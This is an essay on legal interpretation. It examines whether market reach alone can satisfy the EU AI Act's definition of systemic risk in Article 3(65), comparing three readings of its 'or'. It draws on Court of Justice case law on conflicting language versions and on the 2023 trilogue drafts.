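# Market reach in the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk and the meaning of its "or"

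## What Article 3(65) says and three ways to read it

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or EU AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its rules concern AI systems, the finished products that people and firms use, but Chapter V covers the companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots like ChatGPT. These models can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other firms can build them into many products of their own (Article 3(63)). Every provider of such a model has some duties under the Act, and the provider of a model "with systemic risk" has more.

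Article 3(65) defines systemic risk partly by a model's effect on the European market. That effect may come from the model's "reach", roughly how widely people use it, or from harm to things like health, safety and fundamental rights. The question is whether reach can satisfy that part of the definition when nobody can point to any of the harms, and what the European Commission, which enforces these rules, would still have to show. A December 2023 draft had "and with" where the enacted text has "or due to" between reach and harm, which is part of the reason the point is open to argument.

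### Why the classification matters

A provider whose model falls in the class takes on four further duties under *Article 55*. It must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the rules on AI models became enforceable a year later, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Commission can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page.

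Article 3(65) also determines which risks a provider must assess and mitigate, so its wording matters even to a company that fully accepts that its model belongs in the class. The company has to assess market impact through reach if that is a systemic risk in its own right, but it can confine itself to harms to health, safety, rights or society if a systemic risk always requires such a harm.

The wording has not changed so far. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, rewrote the definition of "safety component" in Article 3 and added two definitions about company size, but did not change the definition of systemic risk.

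### The sentence and its parts

The English text of Article 3(65) on the European Commission's *Article 3* page has five parts. Labelling each with a letter makes the readings easier to compare.

- S: the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
- M: there must be "a significant impact on the Union market".
- R: the cause may be "their reach".
- N: the cause may instead be "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on any of five things, namely public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. These are the listed harms.
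- P: the sentence ends with "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

Under Article 3(64), a model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as "the most advanced general-purpose AI models", so the standard moves as the best models improve. The value chain runs from the developer of a model, through the companies that build products on it, to the people who use those products. The Act does not define reach, and Article 3 does not put a number on "significant".

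### How a model enters the class

Article 51 sets out which models belong to the class, using criteria that differ from the definition. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, lists two ways a model can qualify. Under Article 51(1)(a), a model belongs if it has high-impact capabilities, judged by technical tools such as benchmarks. Under Article 51(1)(b), it belongs if the Commission decides that it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to those set out in point (a)". The Commission can make this decision, called designation, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

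Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks. With the notification, it may argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. What it must show depends on how the definition is read. If a listed harm is always necessary, the provider could show that none is foreseeable. If reach can be enough, it would also have to address the size of its user base and the resulting effect on the market.

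The Commission decides whether to designate a model using seven criteria in Annex XIII. Five concern the model itself: its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it), training data, training computation, types of input and output, and results in evaluations. The other two concern use. Point (f) is whether the model has a high impact on the internal market due to its reach, which the Commission must presume once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. Point (g) is the number of registered end-users, with no threshold.

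Reaching the figure of 10,000 establishes a market impact caused by reach, which is M and R together, at least if "high impact on the internal market" means much the same as the definition's "significant impact on the Union market". It does not establish systemic risk, because point (f) is one of seven criteria that the Commission has to weigh in an overall assessment.

The requirement of an overall assessment comes from Recital 111. (A recital is a numbered statement of reasons before the articles of an EU law. It helps to interpret them but is not binding by itself.) The text on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page also treats reach as an alternative to capabilities. A model should count as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". That sentence mentions none of the listed harms. But it begins from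 the premise that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", which is hard to reconcile with treating reach as an alternative. How much weight the recital and the annex deserve depends on how the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, interprets legislation.

### Readings A, B and C

Reading A takes the two "due to" phrases as a pair. Both explain where the market impact comes from, so market impact is always necessary and either cause will do:

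A = S and M and (R or N) and P

Reading B breaks the sentence at the comma after "reach". Market impact caused by reach stands on one side of the break. On the other side stands a listed harm, which needs no market impact:

B = S and ((M and R) or N) and P

Reading C makes reach and harm cumulative, in spite of the "or":

C = S and M and R and N and P

N stands for slightly different conditions across the three readings. Under Reading A, the listed harm has to cause the market impact, whereas under Readings B and C the harm only has to be present or reasonably foreseeable.

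| Situation, where S and P both hold | Reading A | Reading B | Reading C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market impact caused by reach, no listed harm | yes | yes | no |
| Market impact caused by reach, and a listed harm | yes | yes | yes |
| Listed harm with no market impact | no | yes | no |
| Wide reach, no market impact, no listed harm | no | no | no |

Reach can be enough without a listed harm under Readings A and B, but not under Reading C. Readings A and B differ only when a harm doesn't affect the market. Such cases may be rare in practice, because a harm that spreads at scale through a chain of companies will usually affect the market as well. A possible exception is a free model that steadily demeans a minority group without changing what anybody buys or sells. As the bottom row of the table shows, a large number of users never satisfies the definition by itself. Under every reading, reach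 counts only as a cause of market impact, and somebody has to show that impact or rely on a presumption of it.

Reading A is the most natural reading of the English. Writers repeat "due to" to give two causes of the same thing, and a market impact "due to" negative effects makes sense. Reading B requires a risk "due to" its own negative effects, which is harder to make sense of because the risk is the risk of those effects.

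The argument for Reading B is that it gives a more sensible result. Suppose a model could help someone make a nerve agent. Under Reading A, this is a systemic risk only because of the attack's effect on the Union market, which seems a strange test for a law that aims to protect health and safety. A defender of Reading A can reply that any sizeable attack would affect the market, so the test still gives the right answer. That seems correct for catastrophes, but less obviously so for slow damage to rights.

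Reading C fits the text least well because it needs "or" to mean "and". It also requires reach in every case, so a dangerous model with a few hundred expert users would fall outside the definition however bad the foreseeable harm, which its defenders would probably not want. The legislature gave biological weapons and offensive hacking as examples of systemic risk in Recital 110, and neither depends on a large user base.

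### Two questions inside "reach alone"

The question of whether "reach alone" can amount to systemic risk may concern either of two cases. The first is reach without a listed harm, where a model is among the most capable in the world and has changed how European firms do business, but nobody can identify a negative effect on health, safety, security, rights or society. The second is reach without high-impact capabilities, where a model is extremely popular but ordinary by current standards.

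The meaning of "or" in Article 3(65) matters only for cases of reach without a listed harm. The word joins R and N, while S stands outside the brackets in all three formulas, so popularity cannot make up for the absence of S under any of the readings. An argument about the popular but ordinary model has to rest instead on what S requires, on "an impact equivalent" in Article 51(1)(b), and on the separate "or" in Recital 111.

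Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) clearly distinguish the two cases in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, an external study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. They define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model, and they argue that risks from reach can arise even when a model is not at the technological frontier. They give four examples in which a small effect on each user adds up across millions: a political slant that sways voters, gender or racial bias that reinforces prejudice, a tilt towards American norms that makes European culture more uniform, and misinformation on subjects such as climate change.

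All four are negative effects on rights or society, and so involve a listed harm. The study therefore supports the idea that reach can matter without frontier capabilities, but its examples don't support the idea that reach can matter without harm. Quoting it on "reach alone" could confuse the two.

The Act handles the popular but ordinary model awkwardly in any case, because S appears to require a link with frontier capabilities, while Article 51(1)(b) lets the Commission designate a model for its impact. The designation clause refers to an impact equivalent to "those set out in point (a)", but point (a) covers only capabilities and gives no impact to compare with. The Commission fills this gap in its published questions and answers on the Act, which describe designation as a way to capture models with "an impact equivalent to the most advanced models" and include the number of users among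 the criteria. One way to reconcile the provisions is to read S as describing a kind of risk that frontier capabilities bring but that a lesser model might also pose. This reading is possible, though "specific to" suggests a closer connection.

### What "their", "having" and "that" refer to

Three small words affect what a person relying on reach would have to prove.

In "their reach", "their" could refer to the high-impact capabilities or to the models, since both are plural nouns earlier in the sentence ("risk" is singular). Counting users is a sensible way to measure the models' reach, but measuring the capabilities' reach requires a narrower count. A frontier model that ten million people use only to correct their spelling has a wide reach, but its frontier capabilities arguably have very little. "Their" more likely refers to the models, because Annex XIII(f) and Recital 111 both use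 "its reach" where "its" can only mean the model's.

"Having" is similarly ambiguous. It may describe the risk, in which case M is a forecast of what would happen to the market if things went wrong. Or it may describe the models, in which case M is a fact about their place in the market that the Commission could observe today. The second reading makes it much easier to prove M from reach alone, without a listed harm. It also fits "their" rather well, since the same models would then have both the impact and the reach.

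The closing words about propagation may attach to the risk or to the negative effects. The three formulas assume that they attach to the risk, so that P is necessary in every case. If they attach only to the negative effects, P drops out where reach is the cause, and Reading A becomes:

S and M and (R or (N and P))

The difference would matter for a provider that serves consumers through its own chatbot and licenses the model to nobody. Such a model may have enormous reach but hardly any value chain across which a risk could propagate. The comma before "that" slightly favours reading the closing words as describing the risk, because it separates them from the list of harms. This is weak evidence, however, because the text exists in 24 equally authentic languages.

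### Whether harmless reach can be a "risk"

Article 3(2) defines "risk", for the whole Act, as the probability that harm occurs combined with "the severity of that harm". If that meaning carries over into Article 3(65), reach without a listed harm must still involve some harm to count as a systemic risk, however the "or" is read.

This does not establish Reading C, because the harm in Article 3(2) need not be a listed one. Article 3 does not define harm, and Recital 5 describes the harm that AI may cause as material or immaterial, "including physical, psychological, societal or economic harm". Suppose that thousands of European firms run their billing and stock control on a single model, and that a long outage would stop them trading. Even if nobody's health or fundamental rights would suffer, there is a probability of severe economic harm, and the market impact comes from the model's reach.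 On this view, reach can qualify only if it brings a risk of harm, whether or not that harm is listed. A popular model that only made firms more productive would not qualify, because it would have a significant impact on the market but pose no risk.

A bolder view is that Article 3(65) is a complete definition and does not depend on Article 3(2). Its supporters can point out that the drafters put "negative" before the effects on health and rights but not before the market impact. A large and wholly beneficial market upheaval could then count as a systemic risk. That is hard to square with the ordinary meaning of "risk", or with Recital 110, where nearly all the examples are harms, from major accidents to discriminatory content. The recital's list is open-ended, but it also says that systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach", which suggests that reach enlarges a danger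 rather than being one itself.

The more cautious view also has a difficulty, because "society as a whole" is a broad category and may already cover the effects of an outage that stopped thousands of firms from trading. Recital 110 covers effects on "public and economic security", while the list in Article 3(65) includes only public security. The drafters may have left out economic security deliberately, or they may have thought "society as a whole" covered it. If every serious economic harm does fall within the list, R adds almost nothing to N, and the legislature had little reason to mention reach separately.

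## How the Court of Justice came to resolve differences between language versions, 1967 to 2025

Close reading of the English text cannot settle the choice between Readings A, B and C, because the English text is one of 24 language versions with equal authority, and none of them is the original. Article 55 of the Treaty on European Union establishes this equality for the founding treaties. The legal basis is weaker for ordinary legislation. Van der Jeught (2025) points out in *The Multilingualism Paradox in EU Law* that the rules on languages only require regulations to appear in every official language, and that the Court of Justice inferred equal authority from them. The Court has also had to decide what happens when versions differ, and it has done so case by case since 1967, mostly in disputes about subjects such as butter coupons, wine and calves.

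### From a bus accident to a general rule

The first case, *van der Vecht* (1967), concerned a man who worked in Belgium for a Dutch company. The company housed him on the Dutch side of the border and sent him across by bus each day, and he was seriously injured when the bus crashed. The company apparently had no insurance in either country, so the courts had to decide whether Dutch or Belgian insurance law applied. That depended on a European regulation on social security. Its Dutch version referred to the undertaking by which workers "are normally employed", which seemed to point to Belgian law. The French version referred to the establishment to which the worker is normally "attached", and the German and Italian versions were close to the French.

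The Court held that nobody should read the passage in isolation and that, in cases of doubt, a reader must turn to the other language versions. It then adopted the meaning that the other three shared. The Commission had pointed out that the preparatory documents were in French only, and Advocate General Gand, a member of the Court who gave an independent opinion before the judges decided, concluded that the French text should prevail. The judges did not take up this argument, so the language of drafting has had no special authority from the start.

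*Linguistic Comparison within CJEU's Decision-Making* (Bajčić, 2020) treats *Stauder* (1969) as a landmark. The case concerned a Commission decision that let certain people buy butter at a reduced price in exchange for a coupon. The German and Dutch versions required the coupon to bear the buyer's name, while the French and Italian versions required only an "individualised" coupon. A German recipient objected that having to show his name violated his dignity. The Court held that the decision must be interpreted according to its author's real intention and its aim, in the light of all four versions. It chose the less demanding reading, which did not require a name, because that was enough to make the scheme work.

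The Court still uses a formula that dates from *Regina v Bouchereau* (1977). A London magistrates' court, considering whether to recommend the deportation of a French worker with drug convictions, asked whether a recommendation was a "measure" under a directive that limited the expulsion of foreign workers. The terms did not match across the language versions, and the Court concluded, as Bajčić notes, that no legal consequences could follow from the terminology. It held that when versions diverge, a provision must be interpreted by the purpose and general scheme of the rules to which it belongs.

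National courts of last instance have to refer questions of EU law to the Court of Justice. In *CILFIT* (1982), Italy's Corte di Cassazione asked whether this applied even when the answer was obvious. The Court allowed an exception where there is no reasonable doubt, but made it hard to use. It held that all versions are equally authentic, so interpretation "involves a comparison of the different language versions". Even where the versions agree, a term may mean something different in EU law from what it means in national law, and judges must read each provision in its context and in the light of EU law as a whole.

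Taken literally, the requirement to compare every language version was impossible to meet, and it became harder with each new official language. In his opinion in *Consorzio Italian Management* (2021), Advocate General Bobek remarked that the system worked because nobody applied *CILFIT*. The Court's Grand Chamber kept the principles of *CILFIT* in that case but accepted that a national court cannot be expected to examine every version. The national court must still consider the differences it knows of, especially those that the parties set out and that prove to be real. Van der Jeught infers that the main burden of finding a difference and showing that it exists now falls on the party that wants to rely on it.

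### The method step by step

The cases amount to a method with four steps.

1. Compare the versions. One text is never a sufficient basis for an interpretation.
2. Give no version priority. Neither the drafters' working language nor the number of speakers matters. In the Court of Justice's *The Queen v Commissioners of Customs and Excise* (1998), usually called *EMU Tabac*, British smokers bought cigarettes in Luxembourg through an agent in order to pay the lower duty there. The Danish and Greek texts made it especially clear that buyers had to transport the goods themselves. The traders asked the Court to disregard those two texts, partly because so few people lived in the countries concerned. The Court refused, and the traders lost.
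3. Draw no conclusion from a majority. Advocate General Kokott stated this in a 2018 opinion that Bajčić quotes, and derived it from the equal standing of the versions.
4. Decide by purpose and general scheme. The purpose is what the law is meant to achieve. The general scheme is the way its parts fit together, including its definitions and neighbouring articles.

Where several readings remain open, the Court also prefers the one that leaves the provision with some effect.

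The Court compares language versions less often than these statements suggest. Bajčić cites a count by Baaij, who found that the Court compared versions in 4.2% of its preliminary rulings between 1960 and 2010. It compared all the language versions in only 1.4% of its judgments. Bajčić's own search of the case law for 2018 found 14 judgments with a real comparison.

Even in those cases the comparison may be brief. Comparison often shows only that the wording is in doubt. One of the 14 cases concerned Danish farmers who had broken the conditions attached to their subsidies. Under the French text, the subsidy was reduced for the year in which the authorities found the breach, while under the other ten original versions it was reduced for the year in which the breach occurred. The Court noted the difference but did not examine the versions in detail. It relied on the purpose and general scheme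 of the legislation, and on principles such as proportionality and equal treatment.

### What "and" and "or" can mean

Two texts do not necessarily conflict when one says "and" and the other says "or", because each word has several meanings. The linguist Johanna Mattissen (2019), in *Coordination, ambiguity and divergence in legal acts of the European Union*, gives the invented rule that "adult and disabled persons may file a petition". If "and" joins two conditions, a petitioner must be both an adult and disabled. If it joins two groups, any adult may file and so may any disabled person, which makes "and" much the same as "or" here.

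"Or" can be exclusive (one or the other, but not both) or inclusive (one, the other or both). The difference affected how much France had to pay for ignoring a judgment (C-304/02). The EC Treaty allowed the Court to impose "a lump sum or penalty payment" in such cases, and Mattissen uses the case to show that the sentence alone doesn't exclude either meaning. In 2005 the Court decided that it could impose both at once, since a penalty payment pushes a state to comply and a lump sum deals with the damage from its past failure. Reading C would need "or" to require both, but an inclusive "or" only permits both.

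An inclusive "or" in one version and a cumulative "and" in another therefore give the same result whenever both conditions hold. The results differ only when one condition holds without the other, and sometimes no such difference can arise. A 2011 directive gives certain rights to people to whom "paragraphs 4 or 5 apply" in English, but paragraphs 4 "et" 5 in French. Paragraph 4 concerns refugees who lose their status, and paragraph 5 concerns people who never receive it. Nobody can be in both positions, so the French "et" must be joining two groups, and Mattissen concludes that the versions differ in wording but not in effect.

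The choice between Readings A and B is a matter of where to put the brackets, and this too is a familiar problem. Suppose that a rule covers anyone who is an EU citizen or lives in a Member State and has a job. In an example much like this one, Mattissen shows that grammar permits two structures:

(citizen or resident) and employed

citizen or (resident and employed)

An unemployed EU citizen qualifies under the lower formula but not the upper one. Writers can sometimes show which structure they mean by repeating a word. Mattissen's *Semantics of coordinators in EU languages* (2021) gives a German example in which "the friends of Peter and Paul" are the friends they share, while "the friends of Peter and of Paul" are two sets of people. But French grammar requires the repeated preposition in some phrases, whatever the writer means. When a preposition appears twice in one language version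 and once in another, the difference may therefore be only grammatical, and the same caution applies to the repeated "due to" in Article 3(65).

### Disputes over a single conjunction

In 1989 the Commission fined producers of welded steel mesh, used to reinforce concrete, for fixing prices and sharing markets. It fined the Italian producer Ferriere Nord 320,000 ecus (the ecu preceded the euro) for its part in agreements about the French market. Ferriere Nord admitted taking part and did not dispute that the agreements were meant to fix prices and quotas, but it argued that its position in France was too weak for its participation to affect competition.

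The treaty's cartel rule covered agreements with the "object or effect" of restricting competition. The Italian version had "e", meaning "and", so Ferriere Nord argued that the Commission had to prove a harmful effect as well as a harmful object. The Court of First Instance rejected the argument in *Ferriere Nord SpA v Commission of the European Communities* (1995).

On appeal the company argued that other language versions should be considered only where a text is unclear, and that its own text was clear. In *Ferriere Nord SpA v Commission of the European Communities* (1997), the Court of Justice agreed that the Italian version, taken by itself, was "clear and unambiguous" and required both object and effect. It still rejected the argument, because every other version had "or". The judges did not discuss the purpose of the cartel rule on this point. The principle that a majority of versions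 proves nothing therefore seems not to apply, or barely to apply, when one version differs from all the others. *Van der Vecht* fits the same pattern.

In two tax cases from 2000, the language versions of a directive on excise duty were almost evenly divided. The English, Danish, Finnish, Greek, Dutch and Swedish versions let Member States put extra taxes on alcohol for specific purposes if those taxes followed the rules for excise duty "and" VAT. The German, Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese versions had "or".

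*Commission of the European Communities v French Republic* (2000) came first. France charged one franc per decilitre on drinks with more than 25% alcohol to help fund health insurance, and the Commission objected to how it calculated the charge. Six language versions of the relevant EU law used "and", which would have required the charge to satisfy the rules for both excise duty and VAT. The Court of Justice reasoned that no tax could do this, because VAT is proportional to price and falls on each stage of production and distribution, while excise duty depends mainly on volume and becomes payable when the product is released for consumption. It held that an extra tax need only fit the general scheme of one system or the other. France won because its charge fitted the scheme for excise duty.

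Two weeks later the same question arose in the Court of Justice's *Evangelischer Krankenhausverein Wien v Abgabenberufungskommission Wien* (2000) (*EKW*), in which a Viennese hospital cafeteria and an Austrian wine merchant contested a municipal duty on drinks. The Court repeated its reasoning about "and" and "or" almost word for word, so *EKW* concerns the same kind of divergence as *Ferriere Nord*. But the conjunction did not decide the outcome, because the duty on alcoholic drinks would have failed under either word. It was a percentage of the price, which did not fit excise duty, and sellers paid it only on the final sale, which did not fit VAT. The Court also found that it served no specific purpose beyond raising money. *Commission v France* is therefore the better authority for the view that "or" can prevail over a slight majority of versions with "and".

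*Posteshop* is closer to an ordinary reading of a law as a whole. Italy's competition authority fined the company €100,000 in 2010 for misleading advertising of its Kipoint franchise network. The EU directive on misleading advertising also covers comparative advertising, which identifies a competitor or its products. Posteshop argued that the directive applied only to advertising that was both misleading and unlawfully comparative. Several recitals in the Italian text suggested this, because they joined the two adjectives with "and" after a single noun. In the French text, most of those recitals used "or" and repeated the noun.

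In *Posteshop SpA contro Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato* (2014), the Court of Justice held that the directive on misleading and comparative advertising covered two separate infringements. Article 1 gave the directive two aims, to protect traders from misleading advertising and to set conditions for lawful comparative advertising. Article 2 defined the two kinds of advertising separately, and the articles on enforcement had "or" in every language version. The directive also treated the two kinds differently, since misleading advertising is always unlawful while comparative advertising can be a legitimate way to inform consumers. The Court hardly relied on the meaning of "and" in the recitals.

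The Court also chose "or" in *DR and TV2 Danmark* (2012), a copyright case that Mattissen discusses. Broadcasters may make temporary recordings with their own facilities. In most language versions, a recital extended this to the facilities of someone acting on behalf of and under the responsibility of the broadcaster. The German version had "or" instead of "and". The Court held that meeting either condition was enough.

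The Court does not always treat conditions as alternatives, though. In *Trento Sviluppo v AGCM* (2013), a supermarket had advertised a cheap laptop that a customer could not find in the shop. The Italian text of the consumer directive suggested that false information was enough to make a commercial practice misleading. Other versions also required the information to be likely to change the consumer's decision, and the Court held that both conditions had to be met. The number of versions on each side does not reliably predict these results. Except where one version was wholly isolated, the judges chose the word that made better sense of the rest of the law.

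### Recitals and drafting history

A law's purpose is not always clear from its articles, so the Court often turns to the recitals. In the French and Austrian tax cases, it used a recital and the neighbouring paragraph of the same article to conclude that the directive was meant to stop extra taxes from obstructing trade.

However, a recital cannot override an article. The Court held in *Nilsson* (1998) that the preamble to a law has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the law's provisions. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005) it added that nobody may rely on a recital to interpret a provision in a way clearly contrary to its wording. In *Posteshop*, where the Italian recitals had "and" but the articles had "or", the Court followed the articles. Recitals have most influence where an article can have more than one meaning, as Article 3(65) arguably can.

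The Court usually uses drafting history as supporting evidence. In *Posteshop* it reached its answer from the text, then found corroboration by tracing the advertising rules back to a 1984 directive that covered only misleading advertising. A 1997 directive added comparative advertising, and the 2006 directive consolidated the two. The Court concluded that the legislature had not meant these changes to alter the rules on misleading advertising, except to narrow their scope to the protection of traders. It had used drafting history in a similar way in *Stauder*, where a committee had proposed amending the draft to remove the need for a name, and a recital indicated that the Commission meant to accept the amendment.

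Private understandings among negotiators are much weaker evidence. In *Antonissen* (1991), a Belgian who had not found work in Britain was resisting deportation. The minutes of a Council meeting contained a declaration that jobseekers could stay in another Member State for three months, but the Court refused to use it because nothing in the legislation reflected it. A change of wording between a public draft and the enacted law is better evidence, since anyone can compare the two texts. But the comparison may not show why the wording changed, because a change made for style looks the same on the page as one meant to alter the law.

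### The objection from legal certainty

A person can correctly understand and follow a rule as written in his own language and still break the law. Van der Jeught, who works at the Court but writes in a personal capacity, considers this unjust. His best evidence is the cases in which people faced penalties.

One of them involved Dirk Endendijk, a Dutch farmer prosecuted for tethering calves. The Dutch version of the directive referred to chains, but he had used rope. In 2008 the Court compared the German, English, French and Italian versions, which used more general words, and held that a calf is tethered regardless of what it is tied with. The Dutch court then had to find that Endendijk had committed an offence, but it imposed no fine because his case had helped to clarify the law. The legislature did not correct the Dutch text until 2015.

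Hans Röser, a German winemaker, added concentrate from Italian grapes to 1,659 litres of young wine, and the first German court acquitted him on the basis of the German text. In 1986 the Court of Justice accepted that this text was unclear and open to his interpretation, but rejected that interpretation because the English, French and Italian versions were unambiguous and fitted the aim of the rules. Advocate General Mancini had called this conclusion "very severe" but could see no other.

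These outcomes seem inconsistent with *Skoma-Lux* (2007). Czech customs officers had fined a wine importer for breaches of an EU regulation that took place before the EU officially published the regulation in Czech. The Commission argued that the company could have read the text online, and the Czech authorities said that an experienced trader knew the rules anyway. The Court held that a state cannot enforce an EU regulation against individuals if the EU has not officially published it in that state's language, even if they could have learned of it by other means. A trader who knows exactly what the law requires can therefore escape a penalty because the official text is missing, even though a farmer who relies on a mistake in an official text cannot.

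According to van der Jeught, Schilling thinks the problem seriously undermines the law's predictability. Most other authors, among them Paunio and Van Meerbeeck, reply that every legal rule is somewhat indefinite and that people can reasonably trust the Court to find an acceptable meaning. This is a fair answer to complaints about vague wording, because laws written in only one language can be vague too. It is a weaker answer to Ferriere Nord, which lost because of the texts in other languages even though its own text was clear.

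The Court's main answer has been that EU law must mean the same thing in every Member State. It has sometimes admitted the drawbacks, as in *North Kerry Milk Products* (1977), where it acknowledged that uniform interpretation may mean reading a text against the "natural and usual meaning of the words", with some loss of legal certainty. Van der Jeught observes that the Court does not repeat this admission in recent judgments.

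The Court can limit a ruling's effect on the past, but only in exceptional cases. It did so in *EKW*, where Austria feared claims for the repayment of years of drinks duty. Only claimants who had already begun proceedings could recover what they had paid. The Court reasoned that it had never ruled on the provision before and that the Commission's conduct may have led Austria to believe the duty was lawful. Before Austria joined the Union, Commission officials had reportedly assured it that the duty was lawful. The Court did not cite the conflict between "and" and "or" as a reason for the limit.

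Van der Jeught proposes that the Court should keep giving one interpretation for the whole Union, while national courts spare people who relied in good faith on a faulty language version. In criminal cases he would rule out liability altogether, unless the person acted in bad faith or could easily have spotted the error. He bases this on the principle that there can be no crime without a law that defines it.

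The Court has not taken up the proposal, and its treatment of the Dutch food importer Heuschen & Schrouff suggests that it disagrees. The company had declared rice paper from Vietnam under a customs rule whose Dutch version differed from several others. Dutch officials had long applied the faulty version themselves, and a court in Amsterdam cancelled their demands for payment because it did not think an importer should have to check other languages. In 2008 the Court of Justice held that the company had broken EU law. In parallel proceedings it upheld a finding of obvious negligence, because an experienced importer has a duty to investigate and to seek clarification when in doubt. The Commission can fine providers of AI models for negligent as well as intentional breaches, and a company with the means to train such a model would probably not be treated more leniently than the importer was.

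## How "and with" became "or due to", December 2023 to July 2024

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without any rules on general-purpose AI models. The Parliament and the Council each added some, and most of the present scheme took shape between October and December 2023 in trilogues (negotiations between the three institutions to agree the text of a law). Under the October and November proposals, wide use alone could subject a provider to extra duties. The December compromise instead put reach into a definition that also required harm. The words "or due to" appeared after 26 January 2024, and nobody seems to have explained them in public.

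### October 2023: duties for systems "used at scale"

Spain held the Presidency of the Council in the second half of 2023. Its note of 17 October to the Member States' ambassadors, filed as the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), outlined possible compromises for the fourth trilogue. Basic transparency duties would apply to every foundation model (roughly what the Act now calls a general-purpose AI model), and heavier duties would apply in two separate cases.

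One was the "very capable" foundation model, with capabilities beyond the current state of the art. The Presidency suggested using the amount of training computation as a proxy for this. The other was a general-purpose AI system "used at scale" in the EU, for which the provider's duties did not depend on capability. The Presidency reasoned that these systems "may bring about higher risks due to their wide adoption". It proposed a threshold of 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end-users, with both figures in square brackets to mark them as provisional. Above the threshold, a provider would have to let approved outsiders test the system for weaknesses, and would have to assess and mitigate its risks, including systemic ones.

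Wide use was therefore enough to trigger the duties, but the Presidency wanted to exempt any provider that could show that its system did not pose "the specific risks associated with a wide adoption". It also considered extending the duties to less popular systems that turned out to be dangerous. The number of users was a quick way to find systems that were likely to cause trouble.

The note also explains that by business users the Presidency meant "developers", the firms that build their own products on the system. This is a much narrower group than all companies whose staff have an account. Annex XIII of the Act still refers to registered business users, but doesn't include this explanation. The Presidency thought developers would be easy to count where their software connects to the provider's computers, but accepted that someone would have to devise a method for systems that developers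 obtain as a software library.

The Presidency gave no source for its two figures, but they match those in the Digital Markets Act of 2022, which regulates the largest online platforms. That law presumes that a platform is an important gateway between businesses and consumers if it has 45 million monthly end-users and 10,000 yearly business users in the Union. Another of its conditions is that the company has "a significant impact on the internal market", the phrase that soon appeared in the drafts of the AI Act. In the Digital Markets Act, the phrase concerns a company's economic weight and requires no proof of harm. The drafters of the AI Act probably borrowed it, which would help explain why the market impact in Article 3(65) does not have to be negative.

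### November 2023: reach as a separate route into the class

The Commission circulated its own compromise on 19 November. According to *EU AI Act update* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2023), the compromise distinguished general-purpose AI models from the systems that developers build on them. The Presidency used the same distinction in its next proposal and tied market reach to models instead of systems.

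The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) of 28 November has the same title as the October note, but it contains draft articles. Its Article A(1), the ancestor of Article 51(1), gave three ways for a model to enter the class with systemic risk:

- (a) The model has high-impact capabilities. The draft presumed this above 10^26 floating-point operations of training.
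- (b) The model has "a significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". The draft presumed this at 10,000 registered business users established in the Union.
- (c) The AI Office decides that the model has capabilities or impact equivalent to those in points (a) and (b).

The proposal no longer included the threshold of 45 million end-users, but it otherwise gave market reach its strongest role in any known draft. A model of ordinary ability would have counted as a systemic-risk model because of its market impact. The Presidency told the ambassadors that the proposal initially classified models by "two quantitative thresholds", computation and business users.

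A provider whose model met point (a) or (b) had to notify the Commission within two weeks, but it could argue in the notification that the model exceptionally presented no systemic risk. The draft's definition of systemic risk did not mention reach. The risk had to be specific to high-impact capabilities and have the potential for "serious negative impact on products, capital and services" and on society as a whole. A widely used model without such capabilities would have been classified under point (b), but its provider could then have argued that it posed no systemic risk because it lacked them. The awkward fit between a definition based on capability and a classification based partly on reach goes back at least to this draft.

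The economic part of the November definition was about harm, since the impact on products, capital and services had to be negative. The neutral phrase "significant impact on the internal market" appeared only in the classification rule, and it later entered the definition without the word "negative". The argument that a large and beneficial market upheaval can be a systemic risk relies partly on the absence of that word. The November text suggests that the word is absent because drafters moved a phrase from one provision to another, and perhaps not because they decided that benefits could count as risks.

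### The compromise of 6 December 2023

The fifth and last political trilogue began on the afternoon of 6 December. France, Germany and Italy had pressed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on foundation models. Agence Europe, a news service on EU affairs, reported that negotiators nevertheless settled the issue in the first 22 hours, and that the Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed.

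The text from that day is the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, which the think tank Open Future has put online. Its new definition still required a systemic risk at Union level to be specific to high-impact capabilities, but added that the risk must significantly affect the internal market "due to its reach, and with" negative effects, actual or foreseeable, on the five listed interests. This is Reading C almost word for word, so wide reach without a listed harm would not have met the definition.

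Article A(1) also no longer included reach as a way into the class, leaving only high-impact capabilities and a decision by the AI Office. The drafters had hastily moved the reach criterion to Annex YY, which lists matters to consider in making such a decision. After items (a) to (e), the list has an item numbered "4.", which begins "it has a high impact on the internal market due to its reach". The presumption at 10,000 business users follows, in a bracket that is never closed, and then a criterion of registered end-users with no figure. The other items name things to consider, such as the number of parameters, but item 4 is still a sentence about "it", the model, as it had been in Article A.

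The articles also had not been updated to reflect the move. The route by decision still referred to capabilities or impact equivalent to "points a) and b)", although the decision was now point (b). Article B still required a provider to notify the Commission when point (b) was met, so a company would have had to report a decision that the AI Office had already taken. The December text alone only suggests that the article once contained a separate reach criterion, but the November note confirms it.

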